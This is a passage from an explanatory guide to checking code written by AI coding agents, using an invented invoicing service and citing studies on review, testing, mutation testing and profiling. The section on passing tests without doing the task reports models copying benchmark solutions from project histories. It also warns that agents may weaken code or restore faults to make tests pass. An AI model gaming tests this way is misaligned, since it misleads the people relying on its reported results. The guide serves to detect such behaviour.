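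Researchers have counted other patterns across large collections of code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with the output of three models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports very large numbers of unused arguments in the Python code of all three models it examined. These are inputs that a function accepts but ignores, which in the invoicing service could be a discount that is never applied. Both studies examined models that generate code, so their results may not apply to agents that run and revise their work. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often reported functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability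 bugs.

Readers spend some of their time on code that works but may not be necessary. An author on LogRocket's blog built the same web feature by hand in 29 lines and with an agent in 186. Much of the extra code checked inputs the author hadn't considered, and the author spent the review asking whether all of it was needed.

### Edits that the task did not need

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested how much of the code that agents change is unneeded. They collected 7,660 successful patches, sets of changes that solve a task, from agents running on 18 models. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python coding tasks. They divided each patch into continuous blocks of changed lines, then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

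On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' patches. These averages are low partly because a patch with only one code unit counts as wholly needed. In patches with several code units, about a quarter of the units were unneeded, for both agents and developers.

Unneeded code can be harmful. The researchers had a model write short scripts that called the changed code, and ran them with and without each unneeded unit. In 89% of cases the unit changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on some nearby input. An agent asked to correct the rounding of refunds might also make the service accept refunds with no currency. The existing tests would pass either way, so someone would have to read the code or write a new test to find the change.

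Some of these units were probably worth having. In 35.5% of the cases examined, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch with the unit included, so the tests didn't cover something the developer also wanted. In another 44.6%, the developer's patch behaved as if the unit weren't there, so the unit is more likely to be an unrequested change.

A stricter check that took this into account cut the unneeded share to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers, which reversed the comparison. But this check favours developers, because it compares agents' code with the developers' code and the developers' code with itself, so it is still unclear whether agents over-edit more than people do. Only 154 of the study's 3,987 unneeded code units came from debugging steps, so the leftover debugging code that Cotroneo and colleagues saw may be less of a problem with current agents.

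Goel and colleagues also asked models to audit the agents' patches, usually their own. The model had to justify every block and drop any it couldn't. By the stricter check, 66% of the dropped code was unneeded, but the audit found only 36% of all the unneeded code. If a service contained 100 unneeded units, such an audit would remove about 36 of them, along with 18 or 19 that the service needed. It would leave the other 64, presumably because the model had found a justification for them. The owner can use the list of dropped blocks to decide what to read next, but can't assume the remaining code is necessary.

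Models did better in *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in generated code. Given 89 of their own outputs that contained proven vulnerabilities, they flagged 70. Because all 89 were vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

### How many defects readers find

Thelin and colleagues' average of 0.27 came from people inspecting software documents, and people reading code have done better in some experiments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted issues. Those working unaided found a median of 50% of the issues. Most of the issues concerned structure or documentation, so the figure may not apply to errors that make a program produce wrong results.

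The developers also found a median of 50% of the issues when they started from a GPT-4 review, even though that review already listed 42% of them on average. They mostly looked at the parts of the code that the review had flagged. It is therefore better to finish reading the code before opening an AI review.

Ordinary practice may be worse than these experiments suggest. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which, in 54% of reviews, the reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved. That figure is a share of reviews, so it doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers caught.

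None of that code came from an agent. The closest evidence on agents' work is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but broke a requirement. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, yet they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reader's confidence in their own check is therefore poor evidence that the code is sound.

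The overall success rate was 39%, but it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also ranged from 17% among self-described beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. Success rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. This improvement suggests that telling readers what they missed could help, though practice may explain some of it.

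Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that reading slowly finds more defects, since people who noticed a defect also had to fix it. People who spend longer looking at code may not be reading it more carefully, either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners, who looked at code labelled as AI-generated for up to 60% longer but did not scan it more finely. People had written all of the code, including the code labelled as AI-generated, and the researchers did not score how many faults the participants found.

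Real Python's rule of thumb is that most people start to lose focus after about 400 lines or an hour. At the owner's assumed pace of 300 lines an hour, splitting the 20 hours on dangerous code into 20 separate sessions stays within both limits. Reviewers may be tempted to read agents' code faster. LogRocket's author put the review time at eight to twelve minutes for the agent's 186 lines and about three minutes for the 29 hand-written lines, or roughly 900 to 1,400 lines an hour for the agent's code and 580 for the hand-written code.

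Whether to read faster depends on the code. Suppose the 6,000 lines of dangerous code contain 40 defects, and a reader who covers 300 lines an hour notices half of them. That reader finds 20 defects in 20 hours. If doubling the pace cuts the detection rate to 30%, the reader finds 12 in 10 hours, which is more per hour but leaves 28 defects in the code instead of 20. The slower pace makes sense where any remaining defect could be serious. For ordinary code, with a fixed number of hours, the faster pace would find more. The owner can choose sensibly only after measuring how much the detection rate falls.

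### Measuring a reader

You can test how well a reader finds defects by planting known ones in the code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents, used a method that would also work for people. Of its 30 pull requests, 25 contained planted defects and 5 had none. For each defect, the author wrote a check beforehand and confirmed that it detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

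A colleague of the owner could plant 20 defects in some functions of a copy of the service that never reaches customers. The reader then reads the code at the usual speed without knowing which functions the colleague altered. If the reader finds 10 of the 20 defects, the estimated detection rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Any faults reported in the unaltered functions also need checking, because they may be false alarms or real defects that were already there.

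The 20 defects should differ from one another, since 20 copies of one mistake mostly test whether the reader knows that mistake. Repeating a few cases causes a similar problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI reviewers on eight cases, three times each. One method detected the defect in 22 of the 24 trials and another in 14. If the trials were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, but after a correction for the repetition the figure was about 6%.

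The owner should record both whether the reader noticed each defect and whether the reader rejected the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in its own review of 16 of them. A clearer rule about what blocks a release might have helped in those 16 cases, but more careful reading would not have.

Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers inserted bugs into AI-generated code for students, and most were small local changes, such as a different operator or number. A colleague can plant dozens of these in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to plant a misunderstanding of tax law that runs through 40 functions. A reader who is good at spotting wrong operators may not notice that kind of defect.

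The owner can also estimate how many defects remain without planting any. Two people separately read the same 6,000 lines of dangerous code without comparing notes. The first finds 12 confirmed defects, the second finds 10, and 6 of them appear on both lists. The second reader therefore caught 6 of the first reader's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If 10 defects are half of the total, the code contains about 20. In general, if the readers find a and b defects, with c in common, the estimated total is

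ab / c = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the lists had shared 5 defects, it would be 24 with 7 unseen, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 17 with 2 unseen.

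The estimate is also likely to be too low, because readers tend to miss the same defects. The calculation assumes that the defects the first reader found are no easier for the second reader to find than any others. Suppose the code contains 30 defects, of which 10 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Each reader has an 80% chance of noticing any given obvious defect and a 20% chance of noticing any given subtle one. On average each reader finds 12 defects, about 7 of which the other also finds, so the formula again gives a total of 20. It implies that about 3 defects remain unseen, when the true number is about 13. Defects that neither reader can recognise don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

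The estimate can also be too high if the readers look for different things. When one concentrates on permissions and the other on money, their lists hardly overlap. This could easily happen with a person and a model. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, but about 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful. A model is therefore useful as an additional reader, even though the formula would give a poor estimate.

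How much an AI reader catches varies greatly between benchmarks. The strongest agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) detected only about a third of known defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The lower figure suggests that some bugs are hard for both people and models to find, so even a person and a model checking the same code may miss some of the same bugs.

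Running the same model several times does little to solve the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which all five AI reviews of one function raised the same mistaken concern, missed the planted bug and declared the code correct. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, raises a concern like GitLab's about models reviewing code from their own family.

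### After finding a defect

Suppose the reader confirms that the refund code swallows the payment provider's errors. The agent may have handled errors the same way elsewhere, so the owner searches for every place where the service catches an error and carries on. An agent can write the search, but the owner should check that it finds the refund fault, because a search that misses the known fault will probably miss similar ones.

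The owner then adds a test that makes the provider reject a refund and checks that the service doesn't mark the invoice as refunded. The test should fail on the faulty code and pass after the repair, because a test that passes both times hasn't exercised the fault. In Goel and colleagues' study, only 8.7% of the agents' patches that edited tests included a test that the agent had seen fail before the fix and pass afterwards.

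The owner also looks for the instruction that led to the fault. Many teams keep a file of standing instructions that agents read before each task. If the file includes a rule that the service must never crash, the agent could comply by swallowing the error. Telling the agent to "handle errors properly" would leave it to guess again. A better instruction would be that when a refund fails, the service keeps the refund pending, records the error and alerts a member of staff.

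## Testing the system with checks the agent did not control

After reading 360 functions, the owner of the invoicing service still has 2,640 unread. Tests can run those too, and the agent has probably supplied several hundred tests with the code, all of them passing. How far the owner can rely on those passes depends on the test oracle, the programmers' term for whatever determines the right answer. In the tax test described earlier, the oracle is the expected figure of 120 euros.

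Suppose the owner asks for a 10-euro discount for new customers, meaning it to come off before 20% tax. A 100-euro invoice should total 108 euros. The agent subtracts the discount after tax, which gives 110, and writes a test that expects 110. That test will catch a later change that breaks the calculation, but it can't show that the calculation was wrong from the start, because the agent based both the code and the test on the same misunderstanding. Another 500 tests from the same agent might repeat the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and someone has to check whether they capture what the user wanted.

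### How faulty code leads to faulty tests

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models write tests for small programming tasks. Some prompts included a correct solution, some an incorrect one, and some only a description of the task. They counted a test as accurate if a correct program passed it. With a description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests were accurate. With a description and incorrect code, only 47.1% were, and the tests also caught fewer bugs (38.1% against 47.4%). The description alone gave about 72% accuracy, so adding correct code helped very little, while adding incorrect code lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

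On 41 tasks from real projects, the models caught 13.5% of bugs when they saw the correct code and 7.1% when they saw the incorrect code. Even these low figures overstate the models' ability, because these were the only tasks, out of nearly 1,000, for which the models had written any correct tests. More encouragingly for an agent that tests its own work, incorrect code that a model had written itself lowered the accuracy of its tests by only about half as much as incorrect code from elsewhere.

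Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 11 models from 2025. It used 318 methods (functions) from Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. The researchers ran every generated test on both versions. The table shows how often a test passed on only one of them, averaged over the models.

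| What the model saw | Only the buggy code passes | Only the fixed code passes |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

A test catches the bug if the fixed code passes it and the buggy code fails it. Models that saw the buggy code wrote fewer tests like this than tests that only the buggy code passes. The researchers also used descriptions from a model that had read the buggy code and tried to state its purpose. Including these descriptions in the prompt helped noticeably only when the researchers removed the code.

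Zhao and colleagues also criticise one of Huang's measures, which counted every test that incorrect code passes as a sign that the model was misled. In the newer study, about 94% of such tests also passed on the fixed code. This criticism doesn't affect Huang's figures for accuracy and bug detection. The two studies disagree about stronger models. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between a model's coding ability and how easily it was misled, but Zhao and colleagues found that the models that wrote the most bug-catching tests when given fixed code were also the most misled when given buggy code. Better models alone may therefore not solve the problem.

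A third study, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026), followed such tests over time. The researchers put artificial faults into 145 past pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write new tests. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Existing test generators would have discarded these, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given.

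By the end of the project history, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so. So in the invoicing service, when someone corrects the discount, the test that expects 110 euros will fail. An agent told to keep every test passing may then put the fault back.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the SWE-bench Pro benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

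According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, found that one model, Opus 4.8 Max, retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked that access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model looked up the fix in about 55% of all tasks but could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking. The copying inflated the score by 14 points, far less than one might expect from the 63% figure.

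In ordinary work, the owner may want the agent to reuse an existing fix, but if the agent can find a test's answer, passing that test is weak evidence of how the code will handle other inputs. The owner should therefore keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and read every change to the remaining tests separately from changes to the code.

### Checks with a different source of right answers

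The simplest remedy is to write tests from the requirement before the agent starts work. Suppose the owner decides that the late fee is 15 euros, charged once, and never on an invoice in dispute. One test checks that an invoice three months overdue carries a fee of 15 euros, not 45, and another checks that a disputed invoice carries none. The first test should fail until the agent has written the feature. The second passes even before then, because a service without late fees charges nobody, so its early pass doesn't show that the rule for disputed invoices works. Tests like these catch an agent's wrong guess about the request, but they miss anything the owner forgot to decide.

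In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes how a team at Salesforce, a business software company, turns its success criteria into tests, confirms that they fail for the expected reason, and only then has the code written. Afterwards, a table matches each requirement to its test. For one feature, the early work revealed that nobody had settled whether removing a link to a data field should erase the whole value or keep the fixed part of it. The account comes from the company itself and doesn't count the defects the method caught or missed.

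Sometimes the tests already exist. Willison (2026) collects examples of conformance suites, sets of tests that any implementation of a standard should pass. The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, relied on a test suite that served as one. If the invoicing service exports invoices in a standard electronic format, its owner may be able to use tests published for that format, though those tests won't cover the company's own discount rules.

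#### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input, rather than checking the answer for one input as an ordinary test does. A tool generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the invoicing service, the rule might be that no sequence of payments, credits and refunds makes the total refunded exceed the total paid. If a sequence of 30 steps breaks the rule, the tool tries shorter and simpler versions and may reduce it to a few steps, such as a payment followed by a refund that the clerk submits twice.

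Testing a rule on random inputs finds combinations nobody thought to test, and the owner needs to know only the rule, not the right answer for each case. But wrong code can still obey the rule. For example, a service that charges 19% tax instead of 20% can pass a check that refunds never exceed what the customer paid. Rare faults can also be missed, with odds given by the sampling formula from earlier. If one input in 1,000 triggers a fault, 100 random inputs have about a 10% chance of including one that does, while 3,000 have a 95% chance. Most tools improve on this by more often trying values that are likely to cause trouble, such as zero and very large numbers.

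#### Comparison with a second implementation

If the company has an older billing system, the owner can run last year's invoices through both systems and compare the totals. Suppose an invoice has three lines of 0.99 euros each, taxed at 20%. One system rounds the tax on each line to 0.20 and charges 0.60 in tax, while the other calculates tax on the sum of 2.97 and charges 0.59. The comparison finds the one-cent difference without anyone having to work out the right total beforehand. It doesn't show which system is right, so the owner still has to look up the rounding rule.

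Andreas Kling used this method when coding agents helped him translate part of the web browser Ladybird from one programming language to another. Willison reports that Kling required the new code, about 25,000 lines, to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old code. Matching output is strong evidence of a faithful translation, but a faithful translation also preserves any faults in the original. Two new implementations can also share faults, particularly if the same model writes both from the same ambiguous request.

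#### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. Many fuzzers start from valid files, alter them at random, and keep any altered file that reaches code no earlier file reached. They then alter the kept files to reach code deeper in the program.

The invoicing service lets customers upload bank statements, so its owner could fuzz the upload. The fuzzer might find that a statement with an empty date column crashes the import, or that a file that declares a billion rows uses up all the memory. Fuzzing needs almost no oracle, since nobody has to specify the right result to know that a crash is wrong. For the same reason, it misses wrong answers that cause no crash, such as reading "1.000" as one euro when the bank meant a thousand.

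#### Memory and race detectors

A memory detector monitors a running program's memory use and reports errors such as reading past the end of stored text. These errors are common in languages like C, where programmers manage memory themselves. Suppose the service uses a C library to produce PDF invoices, and a very long customer name makes the library read memory that holds another customer's address. The detector reports the read even if the PDF looks normal in the test.

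A race detector looks for two parts of a program that use the same memory at the same time, when at least one of them changes it and nothing controls the order. If the service keeps customer balances in memory, the detector can report two refunds that use the same balance this way, even if both happened to give the right result during the test. It can't find races in code that didn't run. It also usually checks only one program's memory, so if the balances are in a database, two refunds can each read a balance of 70 euros and each pay out 70 without a warning.

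### Why executed code is not checked code

Code coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so that an "if" needs both a yes and a no. This invented function reduces an invoice by a credit and never lets the result fall below zero:

```
def amount_due(total, credit):
    if credit > total:
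        credit = total
    return total - credit
```

A test with a credit of 150 euros and a total of 120 runs every statement but only one of the two branches. A second test with a credit of 50 brings branch coverage to 100% as well. But if the tests check only that the function returns a number, both would still pass after someone deleted the limit on the credit, and the first customer would owe minus 30 euros.

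Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests that run faulty code also detect the fault. They collected faulty programs written by five models, discarded the easy faults, and kept the hardest one for each task, which left 6,066. They then assembled sets of model-written tests that reached as much coverage as possible. The sets chosen for statement coverage made 32.9% of the faulty programs give a wrong result, and those chosen for branch coverage did so for 38.9%. But the tests detected the wrong result in only about 1% to 2% of the programs, so for roughly a third of the programs, a test triggered a wrong result and still passed.

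The figures describe only hard faults, whereas about 59% of the original faulty programs had faults that almost any test could reveal. When models wrote the expected results from the task description without seeing the code, detection of the hard faults improved by only around 6.6% on average. Hiding the code is worthwhile, but a person should still check the expected results for anything that matters.

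Coverage can still be useful. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that some coverage measures helped show which models wrote better tests when the code was known to be correct and the tests were meant to catch future bugs. Coverage was unreliable when the code might already be faulty. For the owner, a low figure is more informative than a high one. If the tests run only 40% of the refund code, they have certainly not checked the other 60%.

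### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a more direct way to judge a test suite. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program, such as replacing a minus with a plus, and runs the tests to see whether any fail. It then restores the code and makes the next change. Each altered version is called a mutant. The whole suite must pass on the original code first, because otherwise a failure may have nothing to do with the change.

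The owner has a tool make 200 such changes at random places in the 300 dangerous functions. For 130 of them, at least one test fails. The mutation score is

130 / 200 = 65%.

Because the tool chose the places at random, the score for all the changes it could have made is plausibly between 58% and 72%. The 70 changes that no test detected, called survivors, are more useful than the score because each marks a possible gap in the tests.

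Some survivors reveal a gap in the tests, and others are harmless. If the tool changes the last line of `amount_due` to `total + credit`, the weak tests above still pass, which shows the owner that nothing checks the subtraction. If it changes `credit > total` to `credit >= total`, even perfect tests would pass. The two comparisons give different results only when the credit equals the total, and then the next line sets the credit to the value it already has. A change like this, which has no effect on the program's behavior, is called an equivalent mutant.

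No program can identify every equivalent mutant, but a model can show that some mutants are not equivalent. Charoosaei and colleagues gave a model the original and altered functions and up to eight attempts to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. It succeeded for 41% of the surviving mutants in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The rest were either equivalent or too hard for the model.

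Suppose a model writes such tests for 45 of the owner's 70 survivors. The owner reads the other 25 and decides that 20 are equivalent and 5 are gaps that the model failed to expose. Leaving out the equivalents gives a score of 130/180, or 72%, with 50 gaps to consider. The owner starts with the gaps that could cause a wrong payment and leaves less important ones, such as a gap in the code that formats a page footer, for later.

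The owner shouldn't simply add the model's 45 tests to the suite. Each one is written as if the original code were correct, so it may preserve an existing fault. The expected result has to come from the requirement. If a test with that result fails on the original code, the owner has found a real defect through the survivor.

It is hard to say what mutation score is good enough. In Charoosaei's study, the projects' own tests detected 59% of the changes in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. The study used pull requests that the existing tests didn't fully cover, so these projects probably do better elsewhere. Even a high score leaves some kinds of fault untested. Mutants are mostly small slips, whereas an agent may misunderstand a whole requirement or leave it out. In Hamidi's study, tests chosen for their mutation score exposed 32.2% of the hard faults, about the same as tests chosen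 for statement coverage.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests from an independent source can be faulty too. SWE-bench Pro takes tasks from the history of real software projects and grades an agent's solutions with tests that aren't included in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

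OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the method. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents that could run the tests and inspect the project then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

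Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. In the invoicing service, such a test might reject a working late fee because the agent had named the function `add_late_fee` instead of `apply_late_fee`. Some instructions left out a requirement that the tests enforced, and others pointed toward the wrong behavior. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. It is probably the most dangerous fault for an owner, because a test that is too strict at least produces a failure the owner can see.

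The audit may have missed some broken tasks, since neither review covered the 445 that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. It also says that a report to the benchmark's repository went unanswered. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because a task with overly lenient tests is broken but still solvable.

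When a test fails, the owner should compare both the code and the test with the requirement before asking an agent to change either. An agent told only to make the test pass may damage working code to satisfy a faulty test.

### Checking the checks

A report that no tests failed covers only the tests that ran. If a service should have 400 tests and the report lists 378 passed, 15 skipped and none failed, 7 are missing, perhaps because a file didn't load. If the 15 skipped tests are the ones for refunds, the report gives no evidence that refunds work. The owner should keep a list of the expected tests where the agent can't edit it, compare the names with those in the report after each run, and find out why any test was missing or skipped.

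Someone also has to look at the results. Willison reports that Cursor announced a web browser built by a large group of agents while the project's automated checks were failing. Other kinds of check need their own counts. For a fuzzer, the owner should record how many inputs it tried and how much code they reached. If the first line of the import code rejects every file, the fuzzer has tested only that line.

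Next, the owner makes each important check fail on purpose. In a copy of the service, the owner removes the permission check from refunds and confirms that the permission test fails because the refund went through, not because the test lost its connection. The owner then adds a late fee to disputed invoices, which should cause a failure in the test that passed from the beginning. To test the comparison with the old billing system, the owner only needs to change one total by a cent. A check that misses a fault planted for it may be as misleading as the healthcare system's backup monitors.

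Finally, the owner tests the packaged program that customers will receive, with its real settings. Earlier tests may have run under different conditions, because a race detector needs a special build that runs more slowly, and a test setup may replace the payment provider with a stand-in or switch off permissions. The owner therefore repeats the ordinary tests on the exact release package, using a test account with the real payment provider where possible. The owner also records the package's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. If the agent makes even a small fix afterwards, the fingerprint changes, and the owner has to run the tests again.

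## Profiling the running system

The owner of the invoicing service now has a release package that passes its tests. But a page that gives the right answer in a test with 20 invoices may still take ten seconds for a customer with 10,000. A profiler can show where that time goes, even in the 2,640 functions nobody has read, and it often shows how the parts of the service fit together.

### How a sampling profiler works

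A sampling profiler interrupts the program at regular intervals and takes a snapshot of its call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. Suppose the refund page has called the refund function, which has called the permission check. A snapshot at that moment lists all three in order. The program resumes after each snapshot, and after perhaps 30 seconds the profiler counts how many snapshots included each function. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the results of py-spy, a Python profiler that takes 100 snapshots a second.

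Many people choose 99 a second instead. Some programs do something every hundredth of a second, and a profiler in step with them could catch the same moment each time. At 99 a second, 30 seconds of a program that keeps one processor busy gives 2,970 samples. Suppose one function appears in 594 of them, or 20%. If the samples are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,970) = 0.014,

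or 1.4 percentage points, so the function's true share is probably between 18.6% and 21.4%. By the rule of three, a function that appears in no samples could still use about 0.1% of the time.

The samples may not be independent. If the function ran only once, for six seconds, all 594 samples come from a single event, and the next 30 seconds might contain two such events or none. The owner can check for this by recording several profiles. If the function's share is 20% in one and 3% in the next, the margin of 1.4 points is much too small.

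A function's share of the running time limits how much improving it can speed up the program. If a function takes 20% of the time, removing it leaves 80%, so the program becomes at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Making the function twice as fast leaves 90%, so the program becomes about 1.11 times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it's a good reason to ignore improvements to a function that takes 2% of the time.

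### Instrumentation and tracing

A sampling profiler doesn't count calls. The 594 samples represent about six seconds, which could be one long call or six million calls of a microsecond each. An instrumenting profiler can distinguish the two because it runs extra code at the start and end of every function. But if that code adds a microsecond per call, it doubles the time of the six million short calls and has almost no effect on the long one, so short functions that are called often look slower than they are.

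Deng and colleagues found that coding agents often don't profile, and when they do, they tend to use cProfile, an instrumenting profiler that comes with Python. It slows the program considerably and records only functions written in Python. In one task involving NumPy, a numerical library, the program spent 80% of its time in C code that created values one at a time, and cProfile couldn't show this.

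The owner needs tracing to follow a request from one program to another. The first service to receive a request gives it an identifier, and each service passes the identifier on when it calls another. Each service also records when its part started and ended and which call it belonged to, and a tool assembles these records into a timeline. If a clerk waits 900 milliseconds for a refund, the trace might show 20 in the web page's code, 80 in a permission service, 150 in the database and 650 at the payment provider. OpenTelemetry, a free set of tracing tools, supports most common programming languages. A trace has a gap wherever a service fails to pass on the identifier. Many companies also record only a fraction of requests, so a rare slow request may be missing.

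### Reading a flame graph

A flame graph, which the performance engineer Brendan Gregg introduced in 2011, combines thousands of call stacks into one picture. This invented example shows a monthly report:

```
[load_rate 45%                     ]
[convert 60%                                   ][tax 15%   ]
[add_totals 80%                                                ][make_pdf 20%  ]
[monthly_report 100%                                                           ]
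```

Each box in a flame graph is a function, drawn above the function that called it, though some tools draw the graph upside down. The box's width shows the share of samples in which the function appeared. The order from left to right is usually alphabetical, so it doesn't show what ran first, and the colours in most flame graphs have little or no meaning.

The full width of a box shows the function's total time. The part with nothing above it shows its self time, which excludes time spent in the functions it called. Here `convert` has a total time of 60% but a self time of 15%, because `load_rate` accounts for the other 45%. Deng and colleagues report both figures to their agents, so an agent can choose between speeding up a function and calling it less often.

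Suppose `load_rate` reads an exchange rate from a file and takes 45% of the running time of a report that covers 10,000 invoices in three currencies. A call count shows that the function runs 10,000 times, although it needs to run only three times. Loading each rate once would remove nearly all of that time and make the report up to 1.8 times as fast.

In a flame graph, changing a function lower in the widest tower may help more than changing the one at the top. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, used a flame graph to compare the functions that an agent and an expert chose to change. The agent changed a function deep in the call stack, while the expert changed one nearer the start of the work and achieved a larger speedup.

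### Waiting, memory, locks and queries

A CPU profile covers only the time when a processor is executing the program. If a page takes 900 milliseconds but uses 60 milliseconds of processor time, the profile does not cover the other 840, which the program may have spent waiting for the database, another service or a disk. A wall-clock profile samples threads, the separate sequences of work within a program, whether they are running or waiting. Threads waiting for the next request can dominate such a profile, so the owner should look only at those handling a request.

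The owner needs to know both how much memory the program requests and how much it keeps. A report that requests 2 gigabytes in small pieces and releases each one quickly may be slow but will not run out of memory. A program with a leak keeps memory it no longer needs, so its use grows over time. Suppose the service holds 200 megabytes after producing 1,000 PDF invoices, 260 after 2,000 and 320 after 3,000. Each invoice leaves about 60 kilobytes behind, so a server with a limit of 2,000 megabytes would run out after about 31,000 invoices. A memory profiler shows which functions requested the memory that the program still holds.

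A lock makes threads take turns, for example when they change the same account balance. If every request holds one lock for 5 milliseconds, the service can't handle more than 200 requests a second, however many processors it has. A test with one user is unlikely to show this limit. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found a lock around five reads from a cache, decided from the source code that the reads were fast, and left the lock in place. With many simultaneous requests, that lock had made the system 141 times slower.

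Databases have their own profiling tools. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has an extension, `pg_stat_statements`, that lists each kind of query with its number of calls and total time. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` command runs one query and reports the time and number of rows at each step. If a search for one customer's 20 invoices reads two million rows, the database probably lacks an index. Because the command runs the query, using it on a deletion deletes the data, so the owner should do that only in a copy of the database.

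The following tools are common starting points for a service like this one.

| Language | Processor time | Memory | Waiting and locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | py-spy | Memray | py-spy with idle threads included |
| Java | async-profiler, Java Flight Recorder | the same tools | the same tools |
| Go | pprof | pprof | pprof's block and mutex profiles |
| JavaScript in Node.js | `node --cpu-prof` | `node --heap-prof` | OpenTelemetry traces |
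| C#  | dotnet-trace | dotnet-gcdump | dotnet-trace with lock events |
| C, C++ and Rust on Linux | perf | heaptrack | offcputime |

### From expectation to measurement

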